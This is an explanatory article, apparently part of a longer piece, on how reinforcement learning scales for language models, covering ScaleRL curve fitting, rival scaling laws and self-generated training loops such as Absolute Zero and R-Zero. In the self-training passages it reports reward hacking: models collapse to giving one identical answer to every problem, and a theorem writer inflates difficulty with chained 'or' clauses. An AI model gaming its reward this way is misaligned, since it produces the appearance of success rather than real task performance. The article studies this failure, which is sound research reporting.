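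For Composer 2.5, Cursor therefore inserted a short hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools. The hint makes the model less likely to make the wrong tool call and more likely to make a valid one. Training then moves the model's probabilities without the hint toward its probabilities with the hint, at that step only. This gives the model separate targets for individual tokens, somewhat as AlphaGo Zero had one for every move. Cursor has not published a comparison showing how much compute this saves.

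Ord suspects that the shortage of information affects the breadth of what models learn more than the depth. Pre-training on text about everything gave GPT-3 and GPT-4 skills that their developers had not anticipated. RL can make a model superhuman at one task, but in DeepMind's early work on Atari games, training on one game usually made an agent slower to learn another. If Ord is right, progress on the tasks laboratories choose will be a weaker guide to progress on other tasks than it used to be. The mixed results from training on mathematics alone, which improved some other skills and damaged others, also support his view.

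### Better recipes and falling prices

Epoch AI objected that Ord draws a large conclusion from a few points on a chart whose compute axis has no numbers. Ord's November version partly fills this gap with an OpenAI chart that has relative numbers on the axis, confirming the hundredfold range. But there are still few points, and outsiders don't know what else OpenAI changed during these runs.

A more serious objection is that the slope depends on the training recipe. Epoch AI cites experiments, at a much smaller scale than o1, in which one RL method improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO. If the slope doubles, a given improvement takes half as many tenfold increases in compute, so the total multiple required falls to its square root. The table shows how much RL would then be needed to match a hundredfold increase in pre-training.

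| Inference worth 100 times more pre-training | With o1's RL slope | With twice that slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times (Ord) | 1,000,000 times | 1,000 times |
| 225 times (Jones's Hex result) | about 50,000 times | 225 times |

Epoch AI thinks the slope has probably improved since o1 and o3, mainly through better and more varied training tasks. OpenAI had little reason to economise on RL at first, since it was a small part of the training cost. The improvement is plausible, but no leading laboratory has published a newer curve to confirm it. The range in the table, from a few hundred to a million, shows how little we can conclude about the long run from the o1 charts.

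Epoch AI also argues that the added expense of long answers is temporary, because the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. On the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score in December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that costs overall fall fivefold to tenfold a year. At that rate, a thirtyfold increase in the cost of an answer would be reversed in about 18 months to two years.

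Some of that fall may be an illusion, because developers often train small, cheap models to imitate larger ones, and Epoch AI warns that such models do better on benchmarks than in general use. The argument also concerns only abilities that already exist. Someone who wants the best available model still pays for the longest reasoning, even if the same result will be cheap in two years. Whether progress can continue depends more on the recipe than on the price of last year's performance.

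### What a shared base model would imply

The gains from o1 to GPT-5 would be easier to interpret if all the models had the same starting point. Kourabi and Patel report, without giving evidence, that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o, and that post-training alone therefore produced 18 months of improvement.

If they are right, Ord's comparisons are cleaner, because a better base model can't explain why each generation needed fewer tokens. But it would also strengthen the case for RL, because it would mean that post-training took GPT-4o's successors from 12% on AIME to near-perfect scores, and greatly improved their programming, without any new pre-training run. Anyone who dismissed RL as inefficient in 2024 would have missed most of the progress that followed.

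Post-training includes more than RL compute, however. Over those 18 months OpenAI also bought new environments, hired experts to write tasks and taught its models to use tools. Tools alone can change a score a lot. When it could run Python code, for example, o3 reached 98.4% on AIME 2025. A shared base would rule out pre-training as the cause of the gains, but it would not show how much came from using more compute and how much from using it on better tasks.

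### Progress since the forecast

OpenAI released o3 about seven months after announcing o1, and GPT-5 four months after that. If laboratories had kept increasing training tenfold at that pace, then by autumn 2026 at the latest they would have used up the one or two tenfold increases that Ord thought remained. A slowdown should then have begun to appear, unless another source of progress replaced them.

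METR's time horizons were still doubling about every 3.6 months in November 2026. This counts against the most pessimistic suggestion in Ord's October essay, that developers may already have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. In November, Ord softened this to say that they may be losing that ability.

The narrower forecast about RL could still be correct, because RL was not the only thing that could grow. Ord's pessimism depended on pre-training having stalled, which was already in doubt. Kourabi and Patel wrote in January 2026 that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google had made significant gains from larger pre-training runs, and that OpenAI had fixed its problems with such runs. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, Epoch AI likewise expected GPT-6 to use much more compute than GPT-5, but warned that a shortage of good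 text or RL environments might prevent this.

A laboratory that increases pre-training tenfold can also increase RL tenfold without changing RL's share of the total budget. But the whole budget then has to grow tenfold, so the period in which RL could grow much faster than everything else would still be over.

Outsiders can't tell how much each of these contributed to the trend. That would require the RL compute, the pre-training compute and the number of tokens per task for several successive models, and leading laboratories keep most of these figures confidential. OpenAI disclosed one ratio, between o1 and o3, and xAI another, between Grok 3 and Grok 4. Neither ratio shows how much compute the later models of 2026 used. Even complete figures would leave some accounting choices open. For example, a company can train a large model with RL and then teach a smaller one to imitate it. Whether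 the large model's training is counted in the small one's budget can change RL's apparent share from a fraction of a percent to most of the total.

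## ScaleRL: fitting a curve to reinforcement learning runs

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) looked for a dependable pattern in the returns to RL, using runs far smaller than those of the leading laboratories. In pre-training, a developer can run small experiments, fit a curve to the results and predict fairly well what a much larger run will achieve. RL on language models had no equivalent, so a developer choosing between two training recipes had to run both at full length or guess.

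The researchers, most of whom did the work at Meta, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. Their longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. They report that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero also took 100,000 GPU-hours, equal to 3.75% of its pre-training compute. However, DeepSeek used older chips and a much larger model.

Most of the experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems with checkable answers. The researchers held back 1,000 of these problems and had the model attempt each one 16 times after every 100 training steps. The pass rate was the average share of correct answers.

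### The fitted curve

Khatri and colleagues found that the pass rate follows an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, when plotted against the logarithm of compute:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

- C is the compute spent on RL so far, and R(C) is the pass rate at that point.
- R₀ is the pass rate at the start.
- A is the ceiling, which the pass rate would approach with unlimited compute.
- C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain.
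- B sets how steeply the curve climbs.

Suppose a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 70% and B is 1. At C_mid, the denominator is 1 + 1, so the model has gained half of the 50 available percentage points and scores 45%.

| Compute | Pass rate | Points gained from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × C_mid | 24.5% | – |
| C_mid | 45.0% | 20.5 |
| 10 × C_mid | 65.5% | 20.5 |
| 100 × C_mid | 69.5% | 4.0 |
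| 1,000 × C_mid | 69.95% | 0.4 |

Someone with only the first three measurements would see them fall exactly on a straight line on a logarithmic axis and predict a score of 86% for the fourth. OpenAI's charts for o1 show nearly straight lines of this kind, so we can't tell from them how close a ceiling might be.

Well beyond C_mid, the formula simplifies to

R(C) ≈ A − (A − R₀) × (C_mid/C)^B

Each tenfold increase in compute then divides the remaining distance to the ceiling by 10^B, which is 10 in the example and about 50 for the longest run, where B was 1.7. With logarithmic returns, every tenfold increase would add the same number of points, but near a ceiling further compute adds almost nothing.

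### Predicting the second half of a run

To test the formula, Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, leaving out the first 1,500, when scores rise quickly and don't yet follow the curve. They then trained the model for another 50,000 GPU-hours. The new scores fell close to the predicted curve, which had a ceiling of 64.5%. For a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, a fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours also predicted the scores up to 45,000.

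Khatri and colleagues correctly predicted that doubling the compute would achieve very little, but this prediction was easier than it sounds. According to the fitted curve, the 8-billion-parameter model had already made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 hours and would reach 98% by 100,000.

A power law, the formula researchers usually use to describe pre-training, would not have shown the plateau. When Khatri and colleagues fitted one to the same data, it implied that the pass rate would eventually reach 100%. When they started the fit at 5,000 hours instead of 1,500, the power law's ceiling dropped to 74%, while the sigmoid's stayed at 64.5%. They also repeated one of their shorter runs three times. The ceilings differed by up to 1.5 points, so they treat differences of less than two points as noise.

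### What raises the ceiling and what only saves time

Khatri and colleagues first compared design choices in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours. They combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, and later varied the model size, batch size and answer length.

| Change | Effect on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's final layer | Ceiling rises from 52% to 61% |
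| A different update rule, CISPO, in place of DAPO's | Much higher ceiling |
| Sending new model versions to the answer-writing chips immediately | Similar ceiling, reached much sooner |
| Different ways of scaling the advantages | Little change |
| Batch size of 2,048 instead of 768 | Ceiling rises from 61.0% to 64.5% |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Ceiling rises from 61.0% to 64.5% |
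| Llama 4 Scout instead of the smaller model | Ceiling rises from 61.0% to 71.0% |

The arithmetic matters because the program that writes the answers and the program that updates the model round numbers differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The update uses the ratio of these probabilities, which small rounding errors can distort. CISPO limits the weight of tokens whose probability has already shifted a lot, but the model keeps learning from them. Under DAPO's rule, the model can stop learning from such tokens.

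The changes in the top two rows of the table appeared to matter less in a second set of experiments. Khatri and colleagues took the finished ScaleRL recipe, undid one choice at a time and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. Nearly all the ceilings stayed within the two-point margin of error. Going back to DAPO's update rule slowed training, lowering B from 2.01 to 1.77, but the ceiling stayed about the same. The more precise arithmetic made little difference to the small model, although it still helped Scout.

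Several of these choices probably fix the same weakness. The original recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than a tenth of the answers exceeded the length limit. A single fix can help such a recipe a great deal, but it adds little once other fixes have made training stable. The ceilings in the early comparisons are also less certain because they came from short runs.

Larger batches, longer answers and larger models raised the finished recipe's performance ceiling. All three require more computation per training step, but the larger model surpassed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the RL compute the smaller one used.

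Larger batches and longer answers also slow early progress. The model made half its total gain in about 2,500 GPU-hours with the standard batch and about 10,900 with the larger one. A recipe that is ahead in a small experiment can therefore fall behind in a large one. In the example below, both recipes start at 20% and have a B of 1.

| Compute | Quick recipe (ceiling 60%, C_mid = 1) | Slow recipe (ceiling 70%, C_mid = 4) |
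|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| 10 | 56.4% | 55.7% |
| 100 | 59.6% | 68.1% |

The slow recipe takes the lead at 11 units of compute. A developer who compared the two at 5 units would choose the wrong one. Khatri and colleagues recommend fitting a curve to each recipe's early scores and choosing the recipe with the higher ceiling. But this only works if those scores are enough to estimate the ceiling.

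### Rival laws and how far they extrapolate

Several groups have doubted that they do. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a sigmoid levels off only after very long training, so shorter runs can't identify its ceiling reliably. The paper instead uses a log-linear law, the formula for logarithmic returns given earlier. This law approximates the middle of a sigmoid well, but it can't hold forever, because it would eventually predict scores above 100%.

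Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that a commercial model's pass@1 and pass@16 on its training problems grew log-linearly with the number of RL steps. Accuracy also rose smoothly on tasks the model had not trained on. The rise in pass@16 is some evidence that RL didn't narrow the range of problems the model could solve, but it was measured on problems the model had trained on.

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, fitted a power law to the share of wrong answers. Under this law, each tenfold increase in compute cuts errors by the same percentage. If the cut were 20%, a model that got 50% of problems wrong would get 40% wrong after one tenfold increase and 32% wrong after two. The law fitted Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and the smaller models' results predicted how efficiently the largest would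 learn. Larger models learned more from the same compute, though the advantage grew little beyond 32 billion parameters.

This law implies that errors eventually fall to zero. Khatri and colleagues' power law, fitted from 1,500 hours, also predicted this, but their run levelled off at about 65%. Tan and colleagues' curves could also level off if training went on long enough.

Cheng and colleagues tested two of the laws, the sigmoid and the log-linear. They fitted both to the first 200 steps of two Qwen runs, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Over the first 200 steps, the two laws were often almost indistinguishable. After that, the log-linear law was more accurate for the model trained only on mathematics. For the model trained on mathematics and code, scores began to level off, as the sigmoid predicted, and the log-linear law increasingly overestimated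 them.

Both laws were reliable on mathematics benchmarks up to about twice the compute. Predictions for programming and planning were less reliable, partly because those scores fluctuated more during training. Khatri and colleagues had fitted their curves only to problems like those used in training, which is an easier test.

The fitted ceilings were much less reliable than the short-range predictions. The table compares the ceilings Cheng and colleagues obtained by measuring compute in GPU-hours with those they obtained by counting training steps.

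| Training and benchmark | Score at step 200 | Ceiling, from GPU-hours | Ceiling, from steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: MATH500 (mathematics) | 87.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Maths: AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 33.1% | 36.1% | 37.9% |
| Maths: LiveCodeBench (programming) | 35.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Maths and code: AIME 2024 | 46.2% | 46.6% | 45.8% |
| Maths and code: LiveCodeBench | 36.7% | 48.5% | 38.0% |

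In the last row, one fit suggests that the model can still gain nearly 12 points in programming, while another fit to the same scores suggests that it has almost finished improving. In the row above, one ceiling is lower than the score the model had already reached. Cheng and colleagues warn that these values do not establish long-run limits.

The choice of performance measure can matter as much as the choice of scaling law. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to play the video games Starpilot and Craftax. They compared agents on the same set of levels, counted the higher score on each level as a win, and converted the results into Elo ratings. With each tenfold increase in compute, the ratings rose by 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax.

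A line fitted to the smaller runs predicted the Elo ratings of runs with a hundred times as much compute. Its predictions were about 80 points too high in both games, roughly a third of the gain from a tenfold increase in compute. Extrapolating the average game score gave much less accurate predictions. Elo ratings, like task lengths, have no upper limit, so they can keep rising after a pass rate has levelled off.

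Zheng and colleagues doubt that a single law applies to every environment. In Craftax, agents at one stage stopped fighting enemies because they had learned to enter a dungeon, which was worth more. For a while, smaller networks did better than larger ones, even though the overall trend looked smooth.

### Dividing a budget between attempts and updates

The returns to RL also depend on how a developer divides the compute. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, a different group from the one above, studied this with about 120,000 hours on Nvidia's H200 chips. They measured a budget by the total number of attempts:

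total attempts = problems per update × attempts per problem × number of updates

Suppose a developer uses 32 problems per update and has enough compute for about a million attempts (1,048,576). The developer could make 4,096 updates with 8 attempts per problem, or use 512 attempts per problem and make only 64 updates that are each based on far more evidence. With enough compute for only 16,384 attempts, the developer could make 64 updates at 8 attempts per problem, or just one at 512.

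Cheng, Xie and colleagues found that the best number of attempts per problem rises with the compute budget. They attribute this partly to interference, in which an update that helps with one problem makes the model worse at another. Among runs with equal compute, those with more attempts per problem progressed more evenly and left fewer problems unsolved.

The best number of attempts eventually stopped rising. It levelled off at 512 on problems the model could already solve 30–60% of the time, and using 2,048 gave no further improvement. It levelled off at a lower number on problems the model solved at most about 6% of the time, because many of the extra attempts went to problems the model never solved.

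Khatri and colleagues found that this division made little difference, but they tried only 8 to 32 attempts per problem. The later study covered a much wider range and showed that a poor division can waste a good deal of a large compute budget. Some runs may therefore have levelled off because of how the developer divided the compute, not because RL could no longer improve the model.

The best number of attempts per problem also depends on the size of the problem set. With 6,000 problems, the model benefited from up to 512 attempts per problem. With 500 problems, 256 attempts worked best, and 512 led to overfitting, meaning the model kept improving on its practice problems but got worse on new ones.

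### What a ceiling on fixed problems means

Khatri and colleagues state that their formula applies to a fixed model and fixed training data. The 64.5% ceiling therefore describes how high one small model could score by training on one collection of math problems with a limited answer length. Some of the 35.5 points between that ceiling and a perfect score may not reflect the model's ability. If the collection contains wrong reference answers, for example, a model that solved every problem correctly would still score below 100%.

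Training on new problems can raise the ceiling. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) fitted the same kind of sigmoid to a model's progress in proving 3,323 theorems, with software checking the proofs. When another copy of the model wrote easier, related theorems for practice, the fitted ceiling was 7% higher than with RL on the original theorems alone. Dropping some of the data changed the fitted ceiling by only about 1%, so this modest difference is probably real.

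Developers can reuse problems during RL training. Tan and colleagues kept the total amount of training constant and varied how often the model saw each problem. Repeating a smaller set of problems up to 25 times worked about as well as using more problems, but repeating it 100 times caused overfitting. A stock of problems can therefore support much more training than a single pass, but repeated tenfold increases in RL compute will soon exhaust it.

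A better base model also changes the curve. Shen and colleagues trained small language models on human chess games, then used RL on chess puzzles. Models with more pre-training scored higher after the same amount of RL and improved more with each tenfold increase in RL compute. A smaller experiment in mathematics showed the same pattern. RL became a better use of compute once a model had enough pre-training. For the smallest model in the main comparison, the best share of compute to devote to RL rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew.

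Long-term progress from RL therefore depends on how quickly laboratories can start new runs as gains from old ones level off. If better base models and harder tasks arrive regularly, a series of runs that each level off can add up to steady or even exponential growth. Without them, exponential growth in RL compute would eventually produce almost no improvement, which is worse than the logarithmic returns Ord inferred from OpenAI's charts.

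ScaleRL shows that raising a ceiling can take much more compute. Allowing longer answers raised the small model's ceiling by 3.5 points, but the model needed more than four times as much compute to get halfway to the new ceiling as it had needed to get halfway to the old one. ScaleRL doesn't estimate how quickly new curves can appear.

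## Absolute Zero and R-Zero: models that set their own problems

Long-term progress from RL needs a steady supply of new problems, which AlphaGo Zero got by playing against copies of itself. In 2025, two research groups tried to make language models similarly self-sufficient. In both projects, the model writes problems, solves them and trains on the results, with no questions or answers from people. Absolute Zero uses a program to check the answers, while R-Zero treats the model's most common answer to each problem as correct.

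### Absolute Zero: puzzles that Python can check

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a single model both to write and to solve short programming puzzles. Each puzzle consists of a program, an input and the resulting output. Take a program that sorts a list of numbers and returns the second one. Given the list 3, 1, 2, it returns 2. The model practises three kinds of task:

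- predicting the output from the program and the input
- finding an input that produces a given output (here, any list whose second-smallest number is 2)
- writing a program from a short description and half of a set of input–output pairs, which must also work on the other half

The model proposes a program and an input, and Python runs the program on that input to get the reference answer. Python also rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different outputs in two runs. Accepted puzzles go into a store. Each time the model proposes a new puzzle, it sees a few from the store and is told to write something different. The store began with one program, which returns its input unchanged.

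As a solver, the model earns a reward for each correct answer. As a proposer, its reward depends on p, the share of its own attempts at the puzzle that succeed:

reward for proposing = 1 − p, or 0 if p is 0 or 1

The model therefore gets no reward for setting a puzzle that it always solves or never solves. Zhao and colleagues applied this method to several open models and tested them on standard programming and mathematics benchmarks.

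| Base model | Programming average | Mathematics average | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 |

The 7-billion-parameter model scored 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 human-collected problems. Larger Qwen models gained more. On tests resembling the puzzles, the two larger models were still improving after 200 training steps, while the smallest had levelled off.

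Most of the gain came from training the model to solve problems rather than to set better ones. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues let the model propose puzzles but trained it only to solve them. The overall average of Qwen2.5-7B, a general model of the same family, rose from 39.8 to 45.4. Training the model in both roles brought the average to 46.8, which is 1.4 points higher.

Much of the improvement in mathematics may have come from ability that the Qwen models already had. Random rewards can raise these models' scores on a familiar test by more than 20 points. The ordinary instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B already scored 46.7, so training on self-made puzzles brought the base model to about the same level as its developer's own post-training had. Llama gained only 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from RL on existing mathematics problems.

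### R-Zero: a vote in place of a checker

Python can't check most questions people care about. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, wanted a loop that could work without such a checker, though they tried it on mathematics, where answers are easy to compare. They started with two copies of the same base model, a challenger and a solver. Each round has three stages:

1. The challenger practises writing questions. The solver answers each one ten times, and the challenger earns most when exactly half of the answers agree with the most common one.
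2. The challenger writes 8,000 questions, and the solver again answers each ten times. The most common answer becomes the label. Only questions on which three to seven answers match the label go into training.
3. The solver trains for 15 steps, with a reward for each answer that matches the label.

If p is the share of answers that match the most common one, the challenger's reward is

reward for a question = 1 − 2 × |p − ½|

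minus a penalty for wording that resembles other questions in the batch. The two projects therefore favour different problems, as the table shows for ten attempts.

| Successes (Absolute Zero) or matching answers (R-Zero) | Absolute Zero's reward | R-Zero's reward, before the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

Absolute Zero gives the highest reward for puzzles that the model rarely solves, while R-Zero gives it for questions on which the model's answers split evenly. The more important difference is that Absolute Zero bases the reward on the share of answers that are correct, and R-Zero only on the share that agree with each other.

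Even so, three rounds of R-Zero raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average over seven mathematics benchmarks by about 6.5 points, from 42.6 to 49.1, and Qwen3-8B-Base's by about five. Two models derived from Llama gained between two and three points. Training Qwen3-4B-Base on human-labelled problems instead gave an average less than a point higher than R-Zero's. R-Zero also raised that model's scores on general reasoning tests, although its questions were all mathematical.

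Training the challenger mattered more in R-Zero than training the proposer did in Absolute Zero. The smaller Qwen model reached only 45.0 when trained on questions from an untrained challenger. For the 8-billion-parameter model, though, such questions accounted for more than half of the gain.

### After the third round

When Huang and colleagues continued the loop, scores fell. They sampled 500 questions and used Google's Gemini to judge how many of the labels were right.

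| Round | Solver's mathematics average | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 71.0% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56.2% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 48.8% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42.2% |

By the fifth round, according to *R-Diverse* (2026), the average was down to 42.9, almost exactly where the base model had started.

The labels got worse because the challenger succeeded in making its questions harder, and the solver's most common answer to a harder question is more often wrong. Suppose that out of ten answers, five make the same mistake, three are correct and two are wrong in other ways. The mistake becomes the label, and because exactly half the answers match it, the challenger earns the maximum reward for the question. If the solver's answers split the same way in training, GRPO gives each copy of the mistake an advantage of +1 and each correct answer −1, which makes the solver less likely to answer correctly.

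But bad labels can't fully explain the decline. A 0.6-billion-parameter model started to get worse after the first round, when 70.6% of its labels were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving with fewer than half correct. Larger models took longer to decline, but every model Huang and colleagues tested eventually did. They suspect a loss of variety, which can happen when a model trains repeatedly on its own output. In a version where one model played both roles, scores peaked after the first round, and by the third only 32.6% of the labels were correct.

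First-attempt accuracy (pass@1) can hide this loss for a while. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) describes earlier work on a "self-improvement reversal", in which pass@1 rises while models give less varied answers and do worse on unfamiliar kinds of problems.

### Models that learn to agree with themselves

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tested majority voting on its own. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B human-written problems without answers. The model answered each problem 32 times and earned a reward for each answer that matched the most common one.

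On two of three problem sets, this worked about as well as RL with the correct answers. On the third and hardest, a collection of 17,398 competition problems, the model kept pace at first, but its performance peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. Its reward rose sharply as performance collapsed, and the model ended up writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer for every problem.

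The optimisation had worked correctly. A model that gives the same answer to every question earns the highest possible reward, because all 32 attempts always agree. Solving the problems also produces agreement, but is harder. Shafayat and colleagues saw no such collapse in accuracy when they trained on only the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The model soon settled on one answer to each problem, after which all its attempts earned the same reward and training had almost no further effect. With thousands of fresh problems, there was always pressure to find a shortcut that worked for all of them.

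Other rewards based on a model's own outputs fail in the same way. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares rewards for agreement among a model's answers and several rewards for its confidence. In every case performance rose and then fell, and when it fell depended more on the base model than on engineering choices. The paper also shows mathematically that all these rewards strengthen whatever the model already prefers, which helps when its preferred answers are mostly right.

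Encouraging the model to explore doesn't solve this. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that a variety bonus that treats all answers alike doesn't change their ranking by probability. If a wrong answer has a 50% probability and the right one 30%, the bonus can narrow the gap and keep the right answer from disappearing, but it can't make the right answer more likely than the wrong one.

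The damage may sometimes be less severe than the scores suggest. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that rewarding majority answers ruined a model's mathematics scores but left its results on programming and general knowledge about the same. The model had learned to give a wrong final answer that its attempts agreed on, while most of its reasoning remained orderly. Rewarding confidence did more harm, lowering results on the other tests as well.

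Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid the collapse. One is to stop training when performance peaks, using a small set of problems with known answers to find that point. Another is to take all the labels from the original base model, so that they stay fixed during training. The last is to train only on the easiest third of the problems, which kept the model improving through three passes. These methods preserve the early gains by limiting the loop, and none of them would let a model keep teaching itself harder and harder material.

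### Filters, variety and the longest run

Work in 2026 has focused on the problems that models write. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) compared the effects of the reward and the filter that decides which self-made tasks enter training. The model predicted the outputs of programs in Python and in a simpler artificial language. With a strict filter, training remained stable under every reward tested, including one based only on agreement among answers. None of the rewards prevented collapse without the filter. Giving the proposer the correct answers even sped up collapse when the solver was learning from agreement, because clean tasks let the solver settle fastest on a consistent wrong answer.

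This suggests that Python may have helped Absolute Zero most by rejecting bad puzzles. Mathematics questions in ordinary language have no equally reliable filter. In *Questioning the Questions* (2026), repairing invalid questions improved the solver under otherwise equal conditions. The paper also points out that measures meant to keep questions varied can count two questions as different when the underlying task is the same. R-Zero's penalty compares only wording, so a question about trains and one about boats could both earn full rewards even if they require the same equation. The paper proposes R-Quest, which scores questions on their validity and on the novelty of their mathematics.

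*R-Diverse* also targets false variety, and its models improved in all five rounds. Qwen3-4B-Base reached 52.6 in mathematics, nearly ten points above R-Zero at the same stage, and Qwen3-8B-Base reached 56.5. Five rounds is still a short run, only two more than R-Zero completed before its performance declined.

The best evidence of lasting improvement comes from a theorem-proving experiment by Bailey and colleagues, who ran a 7-billion-parameter model for 200 rounds, much longer than earlier projects. One copy of the model writes practice theorems for a second copy, which is trying to prove a fixed set of targets. A third copy, the guide, scores each new theorem for relevance and cleanness. The writer's reward is the guide's score multiplied by a difficulty score, so a hard but irrelevant theorem gets little reward.

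Without the guide, the writer learned to make theorems difficult by joining many conclusions with "or", and the share of such theorems rose above 80%. Freezing the writer also failed, because the solver soon learned all it could from the same kind of theorem. With all three roles in place, the system passed the estimated ceiling of ordinary RL in fewer than 80 rounds.

After 200 rounds, the small model had proved more of the targets than a related model with 671 billion parameters could prove in four attempts each. The comparison favors the small model, which had made about 1,600 attempts at each theorem by then. People had also read generated theorems during a long trial run and written the guide's instructions based on the flaws they found. So a model can keep improving for hundreds of rounds on problems it writes itself, but this one had targets from outside the loop and software that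 could check every proof without error, and its fitted curve still levels off.

In theory, such a loop could produce exponential growth. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) treats theorems as points in a network that links related ones. The writer wanders along the links from proved theorems to new ones. If the network is well connected, the set of proved theorems grows by at least a constant factor per round. At 10% growth per round, 1,000 theorems would become nearly 14 million after 100 rounds.

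That would not be exponential progress from a fixed budget, because every new proof takes at least one attempt, so the number of attempts must grow exponentially too. The number of theorems is also a poor measure of their value. Chen and Li address this by measuring how varied the theorems are, since writers in real experiments drift toward theorems that are artificially complicated rather than fundamental.

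Outside mathematics and programming, the loop needs another way to evaluate answers. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge that trains alongside the challenger and solver, so that they can also work on tasks without a checkable answer. A predefined set of answer pairs gives the judge some guidance from outside the loop.

### Training through discussion

Several models might correct one another's mistakes better than one model can correct its own. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* has models debate over several rounds, then trains them to prefer the reasoning behind the majority's final answer. The training signal is still agreement, but the models reach it after seeing opposing arguments. The paper reports gains of 21.5% on MathQA for models working alone and 26.9% on MATH for models in debate.

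*CoMAS* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) made the discussion adversarial. One agent proposes a solution, another looks for flaws, and a third scores the exchange from 1 to 3. The solver gets the whole reward for a 3, the critic gets it for a 1, and they split it evenly for a 2. After training on 2,000 existing questions, the agents gained at most 2.2 points on any benchmark when working alone, and up to 19.8 points in one arrangement where they worked together. Xue and colleagues report that this reward avoided collapse. The small gains for single agents suggest that the agents mostly learned to work together.

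Adding more agents has limits. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, analyse what happens when N agents vote and their answers are correlated. In their bound on the majority's error, the agents count as only

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent voters, where ρ is the correlation. If ρ is 0.5, five agents count as 1.7 voters and a hundred count as just under two. Copies of one model are likely to make many of the same mistakes, much as copies of KataGo shared a blind spot. Liu and colleagues' model also implies that even when discussion helps, the guaranteed gain grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Accuracy can then fall as the agents read increasingly similar arguments and their answers converge.

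More varied agents should help, and Xue and colleagues found that their method benefited from diversity. But models tend to lose that diversity when they interact only with each other. In their survey of self-improvement, Chen and colleagues note that long conversations between copies of a model drift toward the same few patterns regardless of the topic.

### Experience of the world

Some researchers think models should look for new knowledge outside their own output. In their April 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of RL, expect agents to learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. Crouse (2025), in *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, describes this as a proposal for the next phase of AI. Silver and Sutton expect that data from this experience will eventually far exceed the human data that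 today's models use. They point to AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated 100 million of its own.

Absolute Zero describes its method as a step in this direction, since Python returns the real result of running a program. Sutton would probably want much more. In a 2026 Sequoia interview, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he calls synthetic data "just a big mistake". He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company called Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning.

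Javed objects that people have to decide which synthetic data is good, and he asks who would generate it if the engineers at the AI companies all went on vacation. Absolute Zero partly answers this objection, because the model chose its own puzzles once people had chosen Python and the three kinds of task. R-Zero supports it, because its data got worse when nothing outside the model separated good labels from bad.

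Sutton goes further, arguing that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so a program that generates training data can only describe a small and partly wrong world. It can't show how a robot's motors will wear or what another person is thinking. The interviewer replied that self-driving cars had learned successfully in simulation. Javed answered that engineers had to keep correcting those simulations whenever they failed to match real roads. He accepts that agents should practise in simulators, but wants them to build the simulators from their own experience and correct them as they go.

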